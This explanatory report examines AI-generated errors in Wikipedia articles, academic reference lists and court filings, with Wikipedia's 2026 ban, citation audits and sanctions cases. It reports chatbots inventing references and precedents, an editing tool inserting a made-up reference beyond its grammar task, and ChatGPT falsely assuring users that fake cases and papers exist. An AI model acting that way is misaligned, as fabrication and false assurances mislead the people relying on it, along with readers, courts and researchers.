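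The rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* attributes this caution to the risk that a model will go beyond the request and change a sentence so that its cited source no longer supports it. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language, if they know that language well enough to check the result.

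According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, the copyediting exception covers spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and minor changes such as splitting an overlong sentence, but not substantial rephrasing. Some of the students who told Wiki Education they had only used Grammarly would probably have broken this rule if they had accepted whole rewritten sentences. Editors may still ask a chatbot for ideas or for criticism of an article, as long as they don't paste its text into the encyclopedia or a draft.

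The guideline also changes who has to do the checking. An editor who is certain, or nearly certain, that a model wrote a passage can remove it without first finding a false statement, and anyone who wants to restore it must show that it meets Wikipedia's rules. A reviewer who knew that a chatbot had written the invented textile-mill article could therefore remove it without reading pages 88–90. According to the information page, however, editors very often cannot be certain where a text came from. The guideline tells them not to rely on writing style alone, so in doubtful cases somebody still has to check the source.

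OKA's errors arose in translation, which the new guideline still permits. A separate guideline covers AI-assisted translation, and the four-warning rule applies only to OKA. Zimmermann would prefer the same standards for everyone. That seems reasonable, since an unpaid translator who doesn't check a chatbot's citations can make the same mistakes.

### Finding and deleting AI text

WikiProject AI Cleanup, founded in 2023, does much of the work of finding AI text on Wikipedia. Its founders noticed unnatural writing in articles and, 404 Media reports, reproduced similar styles with ChatGPT, which helped them identify typical phrases. Volunteers now search Wikipedia for such phrases, then check the editing history to see who added the text and when. The project's advice page, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, tells them to rule out AI if the text dates from before 2018, and says that suspicious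 text is that old surprisingly often.

The volunteers also check sources. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained AI-written paragraphs citing real German and French works, but the French one was about a different organism. The same report describes an October 2026 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum in which Lebleu said that AI text sometimes cites a real source but misdescribes its contents, as most of the flagged student articles did. Another volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and sources, though Lebleu said that it makes mistakes too.

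Recognising AI text by eye is riskier than the guide suggests. It cites research in which frequent users of language models identified AI-generated articles correctly about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor. But the number of false accusations also depends on how many of the pages the expert checks are human-written. If 10 of 200 new articles were AI-generated, a reader who is right 90% of the time about both kinds would flag 9 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be false. Volunteers do better if they start with pages that already look suspicious, but they still need other evidence.

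Deleting a Wikipedia article usually involves a public discussion, but "speedy deletion" lets an administrator remove the clearest cases without one. Editors added criterion G15 to cover pages that a model generated and no person properly reviewed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that they did so because people could produce bogus articles much faster than editors could delete them. G15 requires specific signs, such as a chatbot's message to its user left in the text or references that plainly do not exist, and a high score from an AI detector is not enough.

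According to the information page, G15 seldom applies. One reason may be that few of the articles flagged in the student audit contained non-existent references. G15 would not normally cover a tidy article with real but irrelevant citations. Editors can nominate such an article for ordinary deletion, cut it to a few reliable lines or, if it is less than 90 days old, move it out of the encyclopedia as a draft.

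### How much AI text there is, and whether the rule has reduced it

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff published the first estimates of AI text in Wikipedia in 2024, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on recently created pages and on pages from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. They calibrated the detectors so that they wrongly flagged about 1% of the older pages. More than 5% of new English pages contained significant AI text, according to Critical Playground's *Wikipedia vs the Machines*. The researchers called their figures lower bounds because the detectors would miss some AI text.

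*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimated that language models had affected articles in certain categories by about 1%. This figure measures influence on those articles, not the share of new pages, so it doesn't contradict the earlier estimate. Neither study measured how many statements were false.

A fall in detected AI text after March 2026 would be only weak evidence that the new rule worked. The earlier guideline and G15 were already in force, and organisations such as Wiki Education had begun sending automatic alerts. The share of student writing flagged as AI fell in autumn 2025, months before the new rule. A ban also gives people a reason to disguise chatbot text, and text from newer models may be harder to detect even when nobody disguises it. Researchers could learn more by checking the sources of randomly chosen new articles from before and after the rule.

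### The arguments for a ban and for supervised use

Supporters of the ban argue that reviewers' time is too scarce to spend on text that its contributor may never have read. The information page adds that even if 90% of a chatbot's text is right, the other 10% is a serious problem for an encyclopedia. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

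AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks by themselves, make the shortage worse. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause far more disruption than a person using a chatbot. Shortly before the guideline passed, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. A simple prohibition is also easy to explain. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the rule for its clarity, while David Lovett, another veteran editor, thought it was not strict enough.

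Some editors object to AI-written articles even if they are accurate. Lebleu told NPR (2025) that readers come to Wikipedia for text that volunteers have written and checked, and could otherwise ask ChatGPT directly. This objection is about what Wikipedia should be, so more accurate models would not necessarily resolve it.

The case for supervised use is strongest in languages with few editors, where a rejected AI translation may leave readers with no article at all. One interviewee said that Korean Wikipedia had about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project to create 1,000 Welsh biographies of people in film, television and music. Library staff fill each article's fact box from Wikidata, an open database,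 so that the model doesn't have to supply some of the details it might otherwise invent. A person remains accountable for all the content.

Zimmermann argues that a blanket ban also prevents contributors from experimenting carefully and openly. The Korean case gives him some support, because editors could see the AI translations and adjust the rules as problems appeared. Under a ban, people who keep using chatbots have little reason to say so. But supervision needs enough reviewers, and Korean Wikipedia ran short of them with only 55 people using the tool. An edition that allows AI text could limit it from the start to the amount its editors can check against the sources.

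AI errors can also enter Wikipedia through its sources. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes point to 2,187 of them. Wikipedia's rules generally treat such sites as unreliable, but a contributor may not recognise one. That contributor could write without AI and summarise the page correctly but still repeat any error in it, and a reviewer who opened the citation would find the claim there.

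## Non-existent references in scientific papers

Wikipedia's editors generally prefer peer-reviewed journals to news sites, but journals also publish errors from language models. The best counts of these errors cover non-existent references, which researchers have searched for automatically in millions of papers.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four online collections. Three of them (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) hold preprints, which are papers authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical articles from peer-reviewed journals.

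### How the count works

The researchers searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and found a match for 95.1%. Many of the other references were not academic works or had titles that the software had misread. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic references and extract the titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched for those on Google Scholar.

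Authors have always garbled titles and cited works that no database lists, so not every reference that still had no match was a hallucination. The unmatched share stayed fairly steady from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the normal failure rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

Suppose that the search fails for 10 of every 1,000 references in papers from 2021, and for 14 of every 1,000 in papers from 2025. The normal failure rate accounts for 10 of those 14, so the estimated hallucination rate is the remaining 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. The method cannot identify which 4 of the 14 are the hallucinations.

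It also assumes that the normal failure rate has not changed. If authors in 2025 cited two extra obscure reports per 1,000 references compared with earlier years, only two of the four would be hallucinations, and the estimate would be double what it should be. Zhao and colleagues used a regression instead of this subtraction, but it depends on the same assumption.

Several findings support their interpretation. The share of unmatched references rose in all four collections. The references came in different formats and were processed by different software, so a fault in one program cannot explain the rise. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher hallucination rates. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and the hallucination rate was 0.441, so estimated AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in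 the rate.

### The estimate for 2025

| Collection | Main fields | References examined | Estimated hallucination rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 19.2 million (from a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

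SSRN has by far the highest rate of hallucinated references, but PubMed Central contributes nearly two-thirds of the monthly total because it is so large. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

They think this is very likely too low, since their search tolerated misspellings and ignored every error outside the title. They also accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, which probably lowers the figure further because authors sometimes cite the same non-existent paper repeatedly.

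The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that compile citations automatically, though they did not test this. Models that search the web should invent fewer references per answer, so the explanation holds only if use of these tools grew faster than the error rate fell.

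### Signs of good faith

Most of the newly affected papers contain a few bad references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that in PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. On arXiv, the increases were 3.6 and 0.1 points. If a few dishonest authors were responsible, one would instead expect a small number of papers full of invented references.

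Authors who accept a few of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them would produce this pattern. In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. At the lowest rate, an author who adds five suggested references to 35 real ones will include one non-existent reference on average. An author who has the model write the whole paper, with all 40 references, will include about eight.

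An author can end up with a made-up reference even without asking an AI tool for any. Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare applications of AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish the grammar and formatting of a paper. The tool inserted a made-up reference, which the journal asked him about a few weeks after he submitted the paper. Topaz told Bove (2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*) that he was deeply embarrassed because, as an AI researcher, he knows about hallucinations.

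Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, found a similar error in print. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited his work, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a permanent identifier for a published work, did not lead to the preprint. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), reports that Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, said a language model had suggested the reference and it had slipped in during drafting. He also said that the authors had checked all the references ChatGPT helped them find. The journal corrected the citation in March, two months after Cabanac reported it. Duane's explanation is plausible, because an author gains nothing by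 garbling a real preprint.

SSRN fits this account less well. The share of its papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 percentage points, far more than in the other collections. SSRN papers in the study average about 64 references, so 100 papers would have about 6,400, of which about 122 (1.91%) would be hallucinated. Two of those 100 papers would be heavily affected and, at average length, would contain at least 64 of the hallucinated references. A small minority of papers may therefore hold about half of SSRN's hallucinated references, even though most affected papers have only a few. By the same calculation, such papers hold well under a tenth of PubMed Central's hallucinated references.

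Inexperience also seems to play a part. Last-named authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last-named authors on comparable papers. The gap was 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Rates of hallucinated references were highest among single authors and small teams. Newcomers are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and single authors have no co-author who might catch the error.

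The names in the invented references are also evidence against a deliberate scheme to inflate citation counts. Real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers, on average, than those named in comparable real references. Someone running such a scheme would presumably cite their own work or a client's, and would need the cited papers to exist.

None of this proves what any author knew. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers, can also cite mostly real works, and a newer model may write an entire fake paper with only one or two bad references. By 2025 the authors with hallucinated references had nearly caught up with their peers in output. That could mean AI was helping inexperienced researchers to write, or that some of them were not writing their own papers. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and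 Quill that some authors can show exactly how an error arose, for example through a translation tool, but that hallucinated references more often reflect wider problems in the paper.

A non-existent reference misleads readers about the support for a sentence. In some papers, such as systematic reviews, the cited studies are also the data. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) that an invented citation in such a paper can amount to fabricated data.

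### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions with the help of automated tools, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the hallucination rate in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators had probably noticed other faults in the same manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references that authors submitted passed moderation, because most of them were in manuscripts that otherwise seemed acceptable.

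To see what journals catch, the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This percentage may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and journals have no reason to remove those. The sample also excludes preprints that journals rejected, including any rejected because an editor spotted an invented reference. The finding therefore shows that journals seldom correct the reference lists of papers they accept, but not how many bad references they keep out by rejecting papers.

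Checks before publication may keep out many fake references. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker to publishers, said the tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work.

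Non-existent references are not consistently rarer in higher-impact journals. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by the impact of their papers. The top group had a markedly lower rate and the bottom group a markedly higher one, but the rates in the eight groups between them ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that referees concentrate on a paper's methods and arguments and rarely ask whether every cited work exists. Software can help, but it is much better at estimating the rate of non-existent references across millions of references than at judging a single paper. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 problem references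 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At that rate, an editor who ran it on a paper with 40 sound references would have to look into about 20 false alarms. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 problem references.

### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

After his own near miss, Topaz and four colleagues audited about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers and published the results in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers grew about tenfold, with the sharpest rise in mid-2024, the same time Zhao and colleagues identified.

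The figure of one in 277, or 0.36%, is a share of papers, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for PubMed Central is a share of references, so the two cannot be compared directly. Affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of 1.4 fabricated references each, so at the 2025 rate 1,000 papers would contain about 3 fabricated references. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so 1,000 of them would contain about 140 at the 0.27% rate. The two estimates for the same collection differ by a factor of more than forty.

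Part of the difference comes from which references each team could check. Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a DOI or a PubMed number. They looked for identifiers that belonged to a different work from the one cited, then searched for the cited title in four databases. A paper that nobody wrote has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another work's identifier or a false one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 hallucinated citations from a major AI conference and found that 29% had this kind of borrowed identifier. If the share is similar in biomedicine, the audit would miss roughly two-thirds of invented references for this reason alone, which would explain a roughly threefold difference.

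Topaz's team also required more evidence for each case, using AI to screen out references that were merely badly formatted and validating results by hand. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. Zhao and colleagues did not have to confirm individual cases, so their estimate includes garbled references that a cautious checker would not flag, along with any change in the normal failure rate.

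Smaller studies that checked references by hand can help show which figure is more accurate. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. They then examined the 100 most suspicious and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. In 22 others, all the suspect references were genuine, and the remaining 13 were unclear. If the same proportion, about 65 in 4,000, held for the roughly 7 million academic publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected.

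In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. They confirmed non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Their software had flagged 2,950 papers, but nine-tenths of those were false alarms. When it flagged only one reference in a paper, it was right about 5% of the time. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 later found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

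Two further studies cover education research. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, looked at more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education. *Testing Our Foundations*, by Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), was written for a February 2027 conference and checked that conference's earlier proceedings. Confirmed hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

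| Study | Papers | Share with at least one non-existent or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's *Lancet* audit | Biomedicine, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | All subjects, five publishers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Han and colleagues | AI in education and related fields, 2023–2025 | 2.2% |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, 2026 | 2.3% |

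Most of these fields use AI heavily, so they should have higher rates of non-existent references than medicine. But the *Nature* sample covers all subjects, and its rate is still about seven times that of the *Lancet* audit, although Naddaf and Quill examined only the 100 most suspicious publications. The audit probably missed most non-existent references, but Zhao and colleagues' much larger figure may still be wrong. A good test would be to run both methods on the same few thousand biomedical papers and look up every unmatched reference by hand.

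Publishers had done little about the cases that Topaz's team found. According to Bove, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been retracted at the time of the audit. A journal may reasonably correct a paper instead of retracting it, as the dental journal did.

### A paper that nobody wrote

Late in 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was reading a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It cited a 2021 article attributed to him, "Education governance and datafication". Williamson works on that subject and has published in the journal cited, but he never wrote the article. When he searched for the title, he found another version, dated 2022, in a different journal, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but not that paper. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) quotes Williamson's account.

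Tay examined what appears to be the same non-existent paper, attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, which had 43 citations on Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create an entry for the missing work, marked as a citation. This is useful for old books and other works that exist only in print. But an entry for a non-existent paper looks much the same, and its citation count grows each time someone cites it.

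It is unclear whether a chatbot invented the paper and 43 authors then copied the reference. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks people may have created the reference by confusing two real works, though he notes that the citing papers come from very poor sources whose dates may be wrong. Authors copied references without checking them long before chatbots existed. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

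Models may also have invented the same title many times. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an analysis of this reference by Spennemann, who argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, two people who separately ask a chatbot about data in education policy could receive the same non-existent paper. Authors who copy a reference from one another usually copy its journal and page numbers too, so the two versions Williamson found, whose details differ, may well have separate origins. Nobody seems to have sorted all 43 citations in this way.

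Zhao and colleagues found that, in all four of their collections, a growing share of references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may pick up such references from Google Scholar or reference-management software without using a chatbot, so they advise against penalising authors on this evidence alone.

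Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real may not help. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the phantom paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page, but the page belonged to another journal that had cited the paper. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake, because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had said it was. It is more reliable to open the journal issue named in the reference and look for the article.

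## Invented precedents in court filings and judgments

In most lawsuits, each side has a strong motive to look for weaknesses in the other's argument, and the precedents it cites are an obvious place to check. Precedents are earlier decisions that a judge may have to follow or may find persuasive. A citation gives the volume and page of a decision, so anyone with a legal database can look it up within minutes. A judge can fine or suspend a lawyer who cites a decision that doesn't exist. Journal referees and Wikipedia's volunteers have less reason to check and weaker penalties to impose, so courts are a good place to see how well stronger review stops a model's errors.

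### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his argument, and it invented them. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March 2023. He had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but had not looked up any of the cases.

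Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cited decisions. Castel ordered LoDuca to supply copies, and Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of the fake decisions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", named real judges and had a properly formatted citation, but it began as a claim over one man's death and then described a different man who had been refused a seat on a flight. Castel thought reading the opening passages would have been enough to expose it.

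Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case. It said yes, and that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he implied that the answer had reassured him before he submitted anything to the court. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If the June version is right, the chatbot's assurance cannot explain the original mistake. Schwartz also admitted that he had looked for the full decision himself but could not find it.

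Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He found that both had acted in bad faith, for different reasons. By April, Schwartz had strong grounds to suspect that "Varghese" did not exist, but he avoided finding out. LoDuca had signed the March document without checking anything, though he said it never occurred to him that the cases were bogus. A lawyer who sincerely believes every citation can therefore still act in bad faith in the legal sense, whereas the same behaviour on Wikipedia or in a journal would count as careless but in good faith.

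The fake case briefly spread further because Castel attached a copy to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image that had no searchable text or links. Three years later only one other court had cited "Varghese", as an example of a hallucination. The non-existent education paper on Google Scholar had 43 citations, perhaps partly because Google Scholar has no editors to make such corrections.

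### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The most recent breakdown is from the legal data company Vaquill (2026), which downloaded his database on 12 October. Of the 2,184 cases it then held, 1,492 were from the United States.

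| Who relied on the hallucinated material | US cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as expert witnesses and judges | about 20 | 1% |

Many people represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, was not surprised that they depend on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). They have little to gain from an invented precedent that the other side's lawyer can expose in minutes, so most who cited one probably acted in good faith. They may also not know how to look up a case, although free tools exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several from the non-profit Free Law Project.

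Charlotin finds cases for *AI Hallucination Cases* through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He says that an accusation from the other side is not enough for an entry. The court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Vaquill counted a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers.

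Charlotin's database includes a fake citation only if someone notices it and a court discusses it in a decision he can find. He will miss it if the parties settle before the court discusses it, or if the judge ignores it and decides the case on other grounds. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the database cannot show which countries have the most errors. Even the American coverage may be incomplete. In early June 2026 the database held 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Comparing the three lists case by case would give a rough estimate of how many decisions all of them miss.

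None of these lists can show what share of fake citations the courts catch. Zhao and colleagues searched for every reference, including those nobody had questioned, so they could estimate that most non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. A comparable estimate for courts would require a random sample of filings.

Much of the database's information about AI use is also inferred. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was the most common tool in the rest, but some lawyers had used products sold specifically for legal research.

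### How two invented cases entered a divorce order

In 2022, Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in Georgia. She had moved to Texas, and he had notified her by publication, which the law allows only after a diligent search for the other spouse. In October 2023, Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not searched properly. The court refused in an order that relied on two decisions that do not exist.

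In the appeal court's ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) traced both decisions to a document that Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had filed to oppose Shahid's request. The document cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. One shared its name, *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, with a real Georgia decision that Shahid relied on in her appeal, but had a different year and page. A reader who searched only for the name would have found a real case.

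Lynch appears to have drafted the order as well. This is common in American trial courts, where a judge may ask the winning side to prepare the order. The judge would therefore have been reviewing a text by someone with an interest in the result, and issued it with both fake cases included. Watkins mentions no objection to them from Shahid's side at that stage, so that side may have missed them too.

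Shahid's side did find them in time for the appeal. In her reply, Lynch ignored the point and cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. She also asked for her legal fees, citing one of the fictitious cases. The appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose.

The fake cases may have saved Shahid's appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that two non-existent precedents were enough to overturn that presumption. If the order had cited real cases but slightly misstated them, the appeal might well have failed.

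Watkins made no finding on who or what had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that Lynch had used AI. Two federal judges gave clearer accounts of errors that began in their own offices. In New Jersey, a law student intern used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and the court published an early draft on 30 June 2025. The judge, Neals (2025), wrote that the draft had not gone through his usual checks, and that he withdrew it after the defence identified mistakes in a letter on 22 July. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that the court published on 20 July. The judge, Wingate (2025), also described it as an unreviewed draft. He replaced it three days after publication, when the defendants had asked for corrections.

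The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the two orders, including misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and invented quotations from defendants. In all three cases, the party that found the errors had a reason to read the ruling closely. That is encouraging where both sides can afford to do so. A person without a lawyer who loses to an invented precedent may accept the ruling, and neither Charlotin nor anyone else would hear of the case.

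Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. This is a simple defence against non-existent cases, because nobody can print one from Westlaw. Someone still has to decide whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it, but they have the text in front of them.

### Good faith and candour

American federal courts require anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, to make a reasonable inquiry into the law first, so believing a citation does not excuse failing to check it. Whether a court can punish an honest mistake depends on who raises the problem. Judge Castel explained that if the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing without penalty, after which a court can punish an unreasonable mistake even if it was honest. If the judge raises the problem,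 as Castel did, sanctions require bad faith.

The duty to check citations does not depend on the use of AI either. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer had cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. She admitted she had not checked enough, but said she had not used generative AI to write that part and could not explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did so without deciding whether AI was responsible.

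Candour makes more difference to the penalty. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for several hallucinated citations and for evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). The judges said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in June in *Lnu v. Blanche*. Vaquill's account of that ruling suggests that quietly fixing the citations is not enough. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing their use of AI or apologising. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

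By comparison, the Tenth Circuit imposed a $1,000 fine on a lawyer who admitted using AI in her own lawsuit against Frontier Airlines, and notified the disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The difference is consistent with the judges' statements about candour, but the cases differed in other ways, including the courts and the errors involved.

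These rules make it harder to infer good faith from a confession. A lawyer who admits to a judge that a chatbot invented a reference may be honest, or may know that judges are more lenient with people who confess, whereas an author who admits the same thing to a journal may have little to gain.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

For about three years the number of cases grew despite the penalties. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Charlotin was adding about five cases a day to his database, whereas only two or three had appeared each month before he started it. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 by mid-October 2026.

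Sanctions may still have had an effect. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while fear of sanctions halved the share with a fake case, the number of fake cases would still rise by half. AI use is now common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study that found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection. Lawyers and judges have also learned to look for hallucinations, so they probably catch some they would have missed in 2023.

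The quarterly count has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The decline may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, but only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases were apparently from earlier quarters. The third quarter would need another 86 to match the first.

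Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. That seems more likely than deterrence. Lawyers, unlike people representing themselves, risk their careers, so if sanctions were the main cause, the lawyers' share of American cases should be shrinking. It was about 40% in June and 39% in October. However, these are shares of all cases since 2023, which change slowly and could hide a small effect.

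Errors may also be getting harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law. Searching for the case name will not expose these, just as a library catalogue did not expose the students' failed citations on Wikipedia. The count of detected errors would then fall faster than the actual number.

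Some lawyers cite invented cases again even after a direct warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then ended his next sentence by citing more non-existent cases. Lynch, too, filed a new set of fictitious cases after her opponent pointed out the first two. A larger fine would probably have done little to stop either of them, because neither seems to have expected the next citation to be false.

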